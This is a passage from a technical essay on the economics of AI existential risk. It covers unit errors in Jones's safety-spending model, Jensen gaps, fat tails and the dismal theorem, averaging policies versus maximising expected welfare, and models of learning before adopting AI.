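- **Risk removed:** α is 6.93, so spending removes 1 − e^(−6.93 × 0.158), or two thirds, of the removable half a percentage point. That is 0.33 percentage points.
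- **Benefit:** 0.0033 × 122 = 0.41 years of consumption.

The model treats a year of output as equal to a year of consumption, so people would be giving up about 1.6 years of consumption for safety worth about 0.4 years. The figure in Jones's slides leads to the same conclusion. If spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, the added safety is worth 0.0025 × 122, or about 0.3 years of consumption.

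The problem appears to be mismatched units. Spending is measured as a fraction of GDP over the ten-year period, so a footnote counts one year's GDP as 1/T, or 0.1. But the same equation uses a value of life of 122, which is measured in years and would be 12.2 in ten-year periods. At baseline, the benefit of safety is therefore ten times too large relative to its cost. Across the simulation, it is five to twenty times too large, depending on T.

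Rewriting the model in months confirms this. The best share of GDP should not depend on whether time is measured in years or months. But with the same period and the same effectiveness of spending, the formula recommends 15.8 percent of GDP if the value of life is entered as 122 years and 41 percent if it is entered as 1,465 months. When both sides are expressed in ten-year periods, the choice between years and months doesn't affect the result.

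With consistent units, the best share to spend in the baseline case falls to zero. The first dollar buys −ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × 122 = 0.693 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 0.42 dollars' worth of safety, and every later dollar buys less. The best share is also zero at each of the other values in the table of inputs. Spending comes closest to being worthwhile at an effectiveness of 0.8, where the first dollar returns 98 cents. It is still worthwhile only in the case with future generations, where the best share falls from 29.5 to 4.9 percent.

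Making the units consistent changes the simulation results just as much. With the units in version 0.5, integrating over Jones's distributions reproduces his finding that the best level of spending is zero in a third of draws. With consistent units, that proportion is about 85 percent, so the best level could be 1 percent of GDP or more in fewer than one draw in six. The mean best share falls from 8.1 percent of GDP to roughly 0.5 percent.

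The case for large spending still holds at higher levels of risk. With the other inputs at baseline, some spending is worthwhile once δ₀ exceeds its switching value of 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, one of the median answers in the survey that Jones cites, the best share to spend is 8.3 percent of GDP. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, some spending is optimal in about half the draws. But a risk of around 1 percent is not enough by itself to justify large spending for people who care only about their own lives.

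The clash goes back at least to version 0.2, from January 2025, which has the same distributions and baseline result. The August 2025 slides repeat the simulation results. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, again reports an optimum of slightly more than 8 percent.

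In the May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives only the rough calculation that begins with $100,000 a person, and notes that it ignores how effective the spending is. That calculation handles time correctly because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years over which people would pay it. The model leaves out the corresponding step. Lashkari's slides compare a rule-of-thumb figure of $1,000 a person with the model's figure of nearly $14,000 (16 percent of $86,000), but do not mention units. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about effectiveness.

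### Errors and assumptions that every draw shares

Ten million draws could not have exposed the mismatch in units, because every draw went through the same equation. More draws would only have made the estimate of the wrong mean more precise. A simulation varies only the inputs the analyst chose, and the rest of the model stays the same on every run.

The simulation always uses an exponential risk function. It varies ξ, which makes the curve steeper or flatter, but never tries a curve on which the first few billion dollars are unusually effective. This matters for spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of a year's GDP, which Jones thinks is easy to justify. In consistent units and at baseline, that spending pays for itself if it removes about 0.55 percent of the removable risk, and his curve implies that it would remove only 0.23 percent. But the height of the curve at $100 billion comes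 from a guess about the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, hundreds of times as much. Safety research has had little money so far, and the first projects to get funding might be much more productive than the curve implies. If $100 billion would remove even 1 percent of the removable risk, it would be worth spending.

The value of life varies between draws, but always around a figure derived from small risks to individuals. In *Existential AI risk*, her published discussion of the paper, Chevalier (2025) instead uses what the United States has paid to reduce a different extinction risk. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, that implies about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.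 Every draw in the simulation has a much higher value. At baseline, a value as low as Chevalier's would reduce the best share to zero, even in the units of version 0.5.

Chevalier offers several reasons why governments might spend too little on such dangers, including the public's difficulty in judging small probabilities and the temptation for each country to let others pay. She does not argue that lives are worth as little as her figure implies, and she accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. Her figure is better evidence of what governments will do than of what they should do, and an analyst has to decide which of the two the distribution should describe.

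Coding mistakes can also affect every simulation run. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, Tom Houlden (2024) adds a pause to Jones's earlier model of how long to run a dangerous AI. The economy grows by 2 percent a year during the pause and 30 percent a year while the AI runs. Running the AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, which a pause reduces by giving researchers time to work on safety.

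Houlden first considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Its effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent, depending on the discount rate and how fast the value of extra consumption falls. He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year. The original results favoured a pause only if the risk fell quickly and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption kept much of its value. In one such case the best pause was 13 years, which cut the annual risk to 0.27 percent.

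In August 2025 Houlden added a note that the code behind these last results contained an error. It had found local optima instead of global ones, and corrected code found that a pause was worthwhile in additional cases. A local optimum is a choice that is better than nearby choices but not necessarily the best available. Optimisation programs often start from one choice, improve it in small steps, and stop when no small step improves it further, so they can miss a better choice farther away.

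A model of pausing can easily have two such peaks. Without a pause the risk is high, so the planner runs the AI only briefly, and making it slightly safer is worth little. A long pause lowers the risk enough to justify a long run, which makes the lower risk much more valuable. A short pause may therefore be worse than none even though a long one is best, and a program that starts its search from no pause will then stay there and miss the long pause.

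In a simulation, the same search would run on every draw and could record "no pause" each time it stopped at the lower peak. The resulting chart would look like evidence that pausing is rarely worthwhile. Starting each search from several pause lengths, or calculating welfare at every length from zero to fifty years for a handful of draws, would reveal the higher peak.

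## Why expected welfare differs from welfare at the expected inputs

For the running model, we found the mean of D without simulation by putting the means of p and b into the formula. This shortcut fails when welfare is a nonlinear function of an input, so an analyst who wants only the average can't always run the model once with each input at its mean. Models of AI catastrophe contain several such nonlinearities. With some of them, the shortcut makes racing look worse than it is, and with others it makes racing look better.

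### Curvature and variance

Suppose an input is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so its mean is 1. If welfare is the square of the input, it is either 0 or 4 and averages 2, but welfare at the mean input is only 1. If welfare is the square root of the input, it averages about 0.71, while welfare at the mean input is again 1. By Jensen's inequality, average welfare is at least as high as welfare at the mean input when the welfare function is convex (bends upwards), and at most as high when it is concave (bends downwards).

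The difference between expected welfare and welfare at the expected inputs is called the Jensen gap. If the input does not vary too widely, the gap is approximately

½ × f″(μ) × σ².

Expected welfare differs from welfare at the mean input μ by about ½f″(μ)σ², where σ² is the input's variance and the second derivative f″(μ) measures how sharply the welfare curve bends at μ.

When welfare is linear in an uncertain input, expected welfare equals welfare at the input's mean. In the running model, racing is worth (1 − p)(1 + b), which is linear in p. Jones treats the one-time risk in his richer model the same way, multiplying welfare with AI by the chance of survival. The analyst who considered values of 1, 5 and 30 percent for p could have entered their mean of 8 percent and obtained the same expected welfare for racing, 1.012 when b is 0.1. A colleague who was certain that p is 8 percent should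 therefore make the same choice. In this kind of model, uncertainty about a one-time risk is a reason for extra caution only if it raises the mean.

The same is true of b, and of p and b together if they are independent. But b is itself calculated from growth rates and death rates through many nonlinear functions.

### Uncertain hazard rates

The chance of surviving T years at a constant hazard rate h is e^(−hT), which is convex in h. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3.9 percent a year. At the mean hazard of 2 percent, the chance of surviving a century is 13.5 percent. But the chance is 90.5 percent at the low hazard and 2 percent at the high one, which average to 46 percent.

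| Years | Survival at the mean hazard | Average survival | Probability that the hazard is low, given survival | Effective hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 83.4% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 36.8% | 54.7% | 87% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 13.5% | 46.3% | 98% | 0.2% |

The approximation gives the correct gap of 1.5 percentage points over the first decade. Over a century it gives 24 points, but the true gap is 33. With a spread this wide, an analyst has to average the model's results directly.

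The last column shows the chance of catastrophe in the coming year for a society that has survived so far. This chance falls over time because survival is evidence of a low hazard. If 1,000 worlds start with each hazard, 905 of the low-hazard worlds remain after a century but only 20 of the high-hazard ones, so almost all the surviving worlds had a low hazard from the start. The hazard within each world has not changed, so a falling effective hazard does not mean that anyone has learned to control AI.

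Economists first studied this pattern in interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked what a dollar centuries from now is worth today if future interest rates are unknown. At a constant rate r, a dollar t years from now is worth e^(−rt) today, the same expression as for survival. Weitzman showed that analysts should average these discount factors rather than the rates, and that the effective rate then declines towards the lowest rate considered possible. If each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls each year by the variance of the rates, with each rate weighted by its probability times its discount factor. In the hazard example, this variance is initially 0.019², or 0.036 percentage points a year, which accounts for the fall from 2.0 to 1.6 percent in the first decade.

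In the same year, Sozou applied the argument to hazards. An animal that stores food may lose it to a thief, and does not know how common thieves are. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, Sozou found that averaging over the possible hazards can turn exponential decline into the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). This happens when the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes small hazards the most likely. With a mean hazard of 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is one third.

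All these results require the unknown rate to persist. If the hazard were redrawn each year, with 0.1 and 3.9 percent equally likely, the chance of surviving a century would be 13.8 percent, barely above the figure at the mean. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, uses two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how much persistent uncertainty raises the value of distant benefits. There is no such record for AI. A hazard that depends on a lasting fact, such as how hard it is to make a powerful system safe, would persist, while one that depends on who holds office would change more often.

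The gap also depends on the range of hazards and the number of years. Jones's two illustrative hazards, 1 and 2 percent, average 1.5 percent, which gives a 54.9 percent chance of surviving 40 years. The average of the two survival chances is 56.0 percent, so using the mean hazard would give an error of only about one percentage point.

### Uncertain growth and length of life

In Jones's richer model, discounting and ordinary deaths together reduce the weight on future years by a rate r, which is 2 percent a year at baseline. If consumption grows at a rate g, his assumptions give the following values for welfare, measured in years of today's consumption:

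- **γ = 1:** 6/r + g/r²
- **γ = 2:** 7/r − 1/(r + g)

Under logarithmic utility, welfare is linear in g, so each extra percentage point of growth adds the same amount. Suppose growth with AI is equally likely to be 2 or 18 percent a year. Welfare is 350 at 2 percent and 750 at 18 percent. The average is 550, which is also welfare at the expected growth rate of 10 percent.

At γ = 2, welfare is concave in growth, g. It is 325 at 2 percent growth, 341.7 at 10 percent and 345 at 18 percent, so growth eight points below 10 percent lowers welfare by 16.7, while growth eight points above raises it by only 3.3. If 2 and 18 percent are equally likely, expected growth is still 10 percent, but expected welfare is 335. Since welfare without AI is 325, the largest acceptable risk falls from 4.9 to 3.0 percent.

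Uncertainty about death rates has the opposite effect. The death rate is part of r, and 7/r is convex, since a person who dies at half the rate lives twice as long. Jones considers a case in which AI halves the death rate to 0.5 percent a year. Suppose the new rate is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 percent. The average rate is still 0.5 percent, but the expected value of 7/r is higher than its value at 0.5 percent.

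| Uncertain input (γ = 2, mean death rate with AI 0.5%) | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| Growth: 2% or 18% | 27.7% |
| Death rate: 0.1% or 0.9% | 34.2% |
| Both, independently | 33.0% |

### Both gaps in one decision

A choice between racing and pausing can involve several of these curves. Suppose that racing exposes society to an AI hazard for 20 years and pausing avoids it. As in Jones's simpler model, society faces the whole 20-year risk at the start. If society survives, AI halves the death rate and raises growth. The table gives D, the net value of racing, with and without uncertainty about each input. In every cell, γ is 2, the mean hazard is 2 percent, and the mean growth rate is 10 percent.

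| | Growth known to be 10% | Growth 2% or 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard known to be 2% | −0.055 | −0.072 |
| Hazard 0.1% or 3.9% | 0.014 | −0.004 |

Pausing is better at the expected inputs. Allowing for uncertainty about the hazard raises the average chance of survival from 67 to 72 percent, which makes racing better. Also allowing for uncertainty about growth lowers the average prize and makes pausing better again, but only very slightly. An analyst who allowed only for uncertainty about the hazard would therefore wrongly choose racing, while one who allowed only for uncertainty about growth would correctly choose pausing but overestimate its advantage.

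Hazard uncertainty can also favour pausing. If AI would prevent pandemics or nuclear war, as some people hope, a society that pauses faces an uncertain hazard from those sources for longer, and the convexity of survival raises the value of pausing. If annual hazards of 0.1 and 3.9 percent are equally likely, that society has a 46 percent chance of lasting a century, but using the mean hazard gives 13.5 percent. These gaps are in the welfare from a given policy. A similar gap can arise in the best policy itself, as the difference between 15.8 and 8.1 percent of GDP in Jones's spending model suggests.

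### Averages that never settle

With a constant annual hazard h, civilisation's expected lifetime is 1/h years, or 50 years at 2 percent. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3.9 percent, its mean is still 2 percent, but the expected lifetime is 1,000 years in the first case and 26 in the second. These average 513 years, about ten times the expected lifetime at the mean hazard.

Suppose instead that every hazard between 0 and 4 percent is equally likely. The mean is still 2 percent, but the expected lifetime is now infinite, because hazards near zero imply lifetimes so long that they outweigh their small probability. If the lowest possible hazard is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected lifetime is 150 years. At 1 in a million it is 265 years, and at 1 in 100 million it is 380. Each further hundredfold reduction adds 115 years, without limit. The expected lifetime thus depends on the smallest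 hazard the analyst is willing to consider, and there is no evidence about where to set that minimum.

Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed, which roughly means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Here, doubling a long lifetime only halves the probability of exceeding it. The standard error therefore doesn't shrink with the square root of the number of draws, as it usually would. A typical simulation's average rises by about 58 years each time the number of draws increases tenfold. About one in ten simulations with 10,000 draws will include a lifetime of more than 2.5 million years, which by itself adds at least 250 years to the average.

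Discounting makes the expected lifetime in this example finite. If later years count for 1 percent less each year, the expected discounted lifetime is 40 years, against 33 at the mean hazard. This works only if the analyst is sure that the discount rate is above zero. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2011) considers a planner who is unsure how much to discount future welfare, and assumes that a rate of exactly zero has no probability and that rates just above it have very little. The value of a constant stream of benefits then has a finite mean but infinite variance, so the standard error from a simulation is still meaningless. When Weitzman adds a similar uncertainty about how strongly the climate amplifies warming, expected discounted damage also becomes infinite. He admits that he reverse-engineered the example to get this result.

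### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's best-known argument, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns very low consumption rather than very long lives. He asks how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, the average value of that extra unit across all possible futures. If people might be destitute by then, that average could be extremely high.

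The argument has four steps.

1. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption. The extra unit is worth e^(−γY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.
2. If Y has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, very low values are so improbable that the average is finite.
3. Nobody knows the standard deviation, so analysts have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. If they begin with no firm view of its size, allowing for the error in their estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same near the middle, but the probability of extreme values falls much more slowly in the Student-t, as a power of their size.
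4. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough.

Weitzman avoids the infinity by assuming that people die if consumption falls below a floor, which he derives from the value of a statistical life. If λ is that value divided by annual consumption, the floor at γ = 2 is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. With λ = 100, his rough figure for an individual life, the floor is about 1 percent, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. With λ = 1,000, which he offers as a possible figure for the value of civilisation, the floor is about 0.1 percent and the multiple is about a million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up at the floor therefore adds about 1 or 100 units, depending on λ, to the amount people would give up today for that extra unit,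 before discounting. He calls the result that this amount grows without limit as λ does the dismal theorem. The floor makes the amount finite for any given λ, but nobody can estimate λ well.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus replies in a draft paper, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), that the theorem requires two unusual assumptions, that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero and that the tail is fat enough. A society whose utility fell without limit would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, but real societies tolerate small risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes lower welfare equally under every policy and do not affect the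 choice between them.

To measure the tail, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Across all falls of more than about 15 percent, the probability of output dropping below a fraction c of its starting level shrinks roughly as c^4.2. For falls of more than 70 percent, it shrinks more slowly, as c^2.4. Nordhaus concludes that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if γ were at least one more than this exponent. For an exponent of 3, γ would have to be at least 4, which he considers implausibly high.

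This conclusion seems too optimistic. The rule of adding one applies to the exponent of the probability density, but Nordhaus's estimates are slopes of the cumulative probability, whose exponent is already one higher, so the threshold for γ is the reported slope itself. For the worst collapses that is about 2.4, which lies between two of the values Jones uses, 2 and 3. Countries in collapse could also trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, so their history is weak evidence about a disaster that strikes everywhere at once. In a later symposium with Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular formulation.

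Most models of AI catastrophe bound the loss from extinction, so the theorem has less force in them. Jones gives death a utility of zero, so people can lose at most the value of the lives they would have had. When γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling, which limits the gains. Growiec and Prettner observe in *The Economics of p(doom)* that only removing that ceiling can overturn their cautious conclusions.

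The growth rate can still produce unlimited losses. Suppose an analyst gives growth with AI a normal distribution with a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, and puts it into Jones's formula for γ = 2. In about one draw in 120, consumption shrinks by more than 2 percent a year forever. Its marginal value then rises faster than discounting reduces it, and welfare is minus infinity. The formula is valid only when r + g is positive, so it does not show this. At −3 percent growth it gives 450, so a simulation would score permanent collapse above even infinite wealth, which would give 350. Draws just above −2 percent give enormous negative numbers, and the average varies widely from one simulation to the next.

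Weitzman's floor solves this problem by counting any consumption below it as death, which makes every draw finite. If we take λ = 6, Jones's value for a year of life, the floor is one seventh of today's consumption, which is also where utility reaches zero in Jones's model at γ = 2. With a floor this high, the results are much less sensitive to the tail than with Weitzman's λ of 100 or 1,000.

### Billions of simulations

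An expected value can exist and still be impractical to estimate. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a model to compare charitable projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction. It found that even for fairly simple short-term projects, much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. The problem was far worse for existential risk projects. When the model allowed for a long future, the estimated average effect switched between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 simulations to the next, and it stabilised only after billions of simulations.

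Rare success explains part of this. Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making any difference to whether humanity survives. In 150,000 simulations, it will make a difference 1.5 times on average, and there is a 22 percent chance that it will make no difference in any of them. Suppose also that a quarter of these rare effects are harmful and that every effect is equally large. Estimating the average effect with a standard error of 1 percent of its value then takes four billion simulations.

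An analyst can avoid this waste by putting the chance that the project makes a difference and the chance that it backfires into the formula as probabilities, like p in the running model. The simulation then only has to estimate how much survival is worth, and all 150,000 draws contribute to that estimate instead of one or two.

The value of survival is itself very uncertain. In the Rethink Priorities model, the future population can grow with the cube of time for 50,000 years, and a difference of 1 percent in the growth rate can change its eventual size enormously. A few draws with very large populations can therefore still determine the average. Nordhaus suggests a way to check for this, using building codes for earthquakes as an example. The analyst plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 and 10,000 years, and sees whether the recommended distance from the fault stops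 changing. An analyst of existential risk can similarly raise the cap on the future population step by step. If the ranking of projects changes with each step, the result depends on the cap, and taking more draws will not change that.

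## Why averaging the best policies does not give the best policy

The average of 8.1 percent of GDP in Jones's simulation comes from draws in which society already knows how large the risk is and how well spending works, but a government setting a budget today doesn't know either of these things.

Suppose the extinction risk without safety spending is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, and every other input in Jones's model is at its baseline. In his published results, which overstate the benefit of safety because of the mismatch in units, society should spend nothing if the risk is 0 and 23.2 percent of GDP if it is 2 percent. Because welfare is linear in this risk, a society that cannot tell which case it is in should spend as if the risk were 1 percent, which means 15.8 percent of GDP. The average of the two budgets is 11.6 percent, more than a quarter lower. The gap arises only because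 the best budget rises less than proportionally with the risk.

An analyst can calculate three different policies from the same distributions:

- **The expected-input policy** is the best choice when every input equals its mean.
- **The averaged policy** is the mean of the best choices in all the draws.
- **The expected-welfare policy** is the single choice that gives the highest average welfare when society applies it in every draw.

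Only the expected-welfare policy is a recommendation for someone who must choose before learning the true inputs. In the example above, the expected-input policy happens to be the same.

### What the planner knows in each run

Climate economists were the first to encounter this problem, in integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate. In *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, Lemoine and Rudik (2017) ask whose uncertainty an averaged policy describes. The modeller doesn't know how strongly the climate responds to emissions, but the planner in each run does, and chooses emissions without facing any uncertainty. Averaging the policies from these runs therefore assumes that the planner will learn the true response just before having to act.

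In a two-period example, Lemoine and Rudik find that the averaged and expected-welfare policies agree only if later policy responds the same way in both calculations and marginal utility falls linearly as consumption rises. In most standard utility functions, marginal utility falls along a curve instead, which gives people a reason to save more when the future is uncertain. A planner who knows the future has no such reason to save, so averaging the policies of such planners leaves out this precaution.

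Monte Carlo simulation can still find the policy that maximises expected welfare if the analyst averages before optimising, rather than optimising on each draw and then averaging the resulting policies. The analyst runs one policy on every draw, averages the resulting welfare, repeats this for other policies, and picks the one with the highest average.

Even the expected-welfare policy may commit society to a whole path of future decisions. Lemoine and Rudik recommend instead calculating a rule that gives the best action for any state that the climate, the economy and people's knowledge might reach. To find the rule, the modeller must estimate the value of reaching each possible state next year, including what people will have learned by then. This takes much more computing than repeated runs with known inputs.

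### How wrong the average can be

Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, measured the error from averaging, using a version of DICE, Nordhaus's integrated assessment model, in which the damage from warming is uncertain. They compared averaged policies with those of a planner who considers all possible futures each year. Averaging gave the wrong size for uncertainty's effect on policy and could even give the wrong direction, so that uncertainty appeared to justify weaker climate policy when it justified stronger policy, or the reverse.

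Averaging could also give contradictory advice about the share of emissions to cut and the amount to spend on cutting them. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the share cut. If the best cut is 20 percent in one draw and 60 percent in another, the average cut is 40 percent, but the average cost is that of a cut of about 45 percent. If the best cut at the expected inputs is 42 percent, uncertainty appears to justify cutting less and spending more. Lemoine and Rudik describe Crost and Traeger's contradiction in this direction, which is the one a convex cost curve produces, but the abstract of Crost and Traeger's article has the cut rising and the spending falling.

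The error can be small. An earlier working paper, *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Crost and Traeger, 2010), also considered uncertainty about how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The averaged carbon tax came surprisingly close to the tax set by a planner who faced the uncertainty every year. But in that model the climate's response was redrawn each year, so there was no fixed value to learn. The averaged path also could not actually happen. For the first part of the century, it combined higher temperatures with lower damage than a feasible path.

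The same working paper shows why we cannot rely on intuition to predict whether uncertainty will raise or lower the best carbon tax. In DICE, output is divided by 1 plus a coefficient times temperature raised to a power. The paper made the coefficient uncertain in one case and the power in another, with ranges chosen to imply similar damage at 3°C of warming. Moving the coefficient one standard deviation down or up gave losses of 1.39 or 3.73 percent of GDP, and doing the same with the power gave 1.74 or 3.75 percent. Yet uncertainty about the coefficient slightly lowered the best tax, while uncertainty about the power raised it considerably. Uncertainty about the coefficient reduces the expected loss because the coefficient is in the denominator, but uncertainty about the power increases it because damage grows so fast at high powers.

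### One budget for Jones's model

Jones does not report the expected-welfare policy for his spending model, but it takes only a few lines to calculate. The calculation here uses his units and distributions, and at first keeps the period at ten years. Society chooses one share of GDP, x, before learning the inputs. Since γ is 2, the best x satisfies

(1 − x)⁻² = E[αφδ₀βVe^(−αx)],

where E means the average over all draws. The left side is the marginal cost of spending, which rises as people have less left to consume. The right side is the average marginal benefit.

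The removable share φ, the initial risk δ₀ and the value of life V only multiply the benefit, and Jones draws them independently. They can therefore be replaced by their means, which gives 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 0.61. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, cannot, because it determines α, which appears in the exponent. With ξ uniform between 0 and 0.99, the average of αe^(−αx) is almost exactly 10.1/(1 + 10x)². The condition becomes

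(1 − x)⁻² = 6.17/(1 + 10x)².

Taking square roots gives 1 + 10x = 2.48(1 − x), so x is 11.9 percent of GDP. This is below the 15.8 percent at baseline inputs, and all of the difference comes from uncertainty about effectiveness. The last dollar of a 15.8 percent budget does little if spending works badly, and it also does little if spending works very well, because earlier dollars have then removed nearly all the removable risk. The average marginal benefit at that budget is 0.93, below the marginal cost of 1.41.

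In Jones's reported average, the length of the period also varies, from 5 to 20 years. Letting it vary lowers the expected-welfare policy to 10.6 percent. Setting each input to the exact mean of its distribution, including 12.5 years for the period, gives an expected-input policy of 14.4 percent. The averaged policy of 8.1 percent is still the lowest of the three.

Spending the wrong amount loses less welfare than these gaps suggest. With a ten-year period, a budget of 8.1 percent achieves about 94 percent of the welfare gain from the best budget, and 15.8 percent achieves about 95 percent. Welfare changes slowly near its peak, so anyone who accepted the published units would have lost little by using either budget.

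With cost and benefit in the same units, the order of the three policies changes.

| Policy | Jones's units | Consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Best share at baseline inputs | 15.8% | 0 |
| Average of the best shares | 8.1% | about 0.5% |
| Share that maximises expected welfare, ten-year period | 11.9% | 0 |
| Share that maximises expected welfare, 5 to 20 years | 10.6% | 0 |

In consistent units with a ten-year period, uncertainty about effectiveness raises the first dollar's average return from 42 to 58 cents, because returns are very high in the most favourable draws. That is still less than a dollar, so the best budget is zero. The average of the best policies is positive only because spending cannot be negative. The 85 percent of draws in which society should spend nothing count as zeros, however bad the investment would be, and the remaining draws raise the average to 0.5 percent.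 A government that spent that much would lose, on average, more than 40 cents of every dollar.

Averaging can therefore make the budget too small or too large, and no simple correction fixes this. The expected-welfare policy also depends heavily on the mean risk. With consistent units and a ten-year period, some spending becomes worthwhile once the mean of δ₀ exceeds 1.7 percent, compared with the switching value of 2.4 percent at baseline inputs. If δ₀ is uniform between 0 and 10 percent, the best single budget is 6.4 percent of GDP.

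### Learning before adopting

All three policies rest on the assumption that society chooses only once. Lashkari points out in slides that Jones's model is static, whereas people decide whether to adopt AI while they are still learning about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this process. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, though it need not involve extinction. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back.

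In the numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster lies ahead is 20 percent, double a survey's median estimate of existential risk, because it also covers lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that one will ever come, from 20 percent at the start to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40. A sector that adopts the technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage it suffers in a disaster is one to five times its output.

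A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output from using it for a year exceeds the expected loss from that year's exposure to the disaster. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster arrives during the year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the value that would be lost. The two technologies start out equally productive, and the old one improves by 2 percent a year. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

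Their formula also gives the date when the first sector should adopt, about year 18 in the slower case and year 9 in the faster one. In a run where the planner knows that the technology is safe, every sector adopts at once. In a run where the planner knows that a disaster is coming, but not when, no sector adopts for at least 45 years. Averaging these runs with weights of 80 and 20 percent gives 80 percent adoption from the start, whereas the best plan starts with none.

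Maximising expected welfare over a single now-or-never choice doesn't solve this problem. Take the sector with the worst potential damage, when the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year. Under the model's assumptions, adopting at once is worth 165 more years of the sector's present output than never adopting, so a planner with only those two options would adopt. Waiting 59 years and adopting if no disaster has happened is worth 334 more years of output than never adopting. If the technology is safe, the delay forfeits only 21 of the 450 years of output the sector could have gained, because most of the gain lies in the distant future. If it is dangerous, the disaster will probably have struck before the sector is exposed.

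At 2.6 percent growth, the now-or-never choice errs in the opposite direction. It never lets the most dangerous sectors adopt, while a planner who can wait lets them adopt after about 43 years. A simulation that offered only the two immediate options would not show either error, however many draws it used.

The exact dates depend on strong assumptions. The delay costs so little in the faster case because growth of 3.8 percent almost cancels the discount rate of 4 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society is risk-neutral, and they write that their parameter values are hugely uncertain. Their most important assumption for a pause is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

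### When learning requires use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reverses that assumption. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by adopting AI, and the more they adopt, the more likely they are to discover it, so society learns nothing by waiting. If adoption is reversible, adopting quickly can be best even when the expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefit, because society can stop once it discovers the harm.

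Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If society can learn and reverse adoption, this limit rises to 39 percent in his set-up. (The formula in his January 2024 draft gives 61 percent, but it has a minus sign where his derivation requires a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, society should adopt fully at the start only if the chance of harm is below 15 percent. At 20 percent, it should begin with about 69 percent adoption and expand if no harm appears.

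A limited release could provide information with less exposure. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either approve an AI system or require a test on a limited group of users, then use the results to decide on a wider release. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. In their model, the chance of learning something rises quickly with the first few users and then more slowly. Under one possible curve, testing on a quarter of the users needed to guarantee a result gives a 50 percent chance of getting one.

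The number of users needed for a conclusive test is an uncertain input. If some harms appear only when everyone uses a system, the test exposes everyone to the danger it is meant to detect. Learning by use then offers no protection against extinction, which is irreversible, and a pause is valuable only if researchers can discover the danger in some other way.

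## Which inputs account for most of the variance

A pause or a limited test is useful only if people learn something that could change the decision, so an analyst needs to know which uncertain inputs matter most. Variance decomposition measures how much of the spread in a simulation's results comes from each input.

### First-order and total-order indices

The usual measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

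S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

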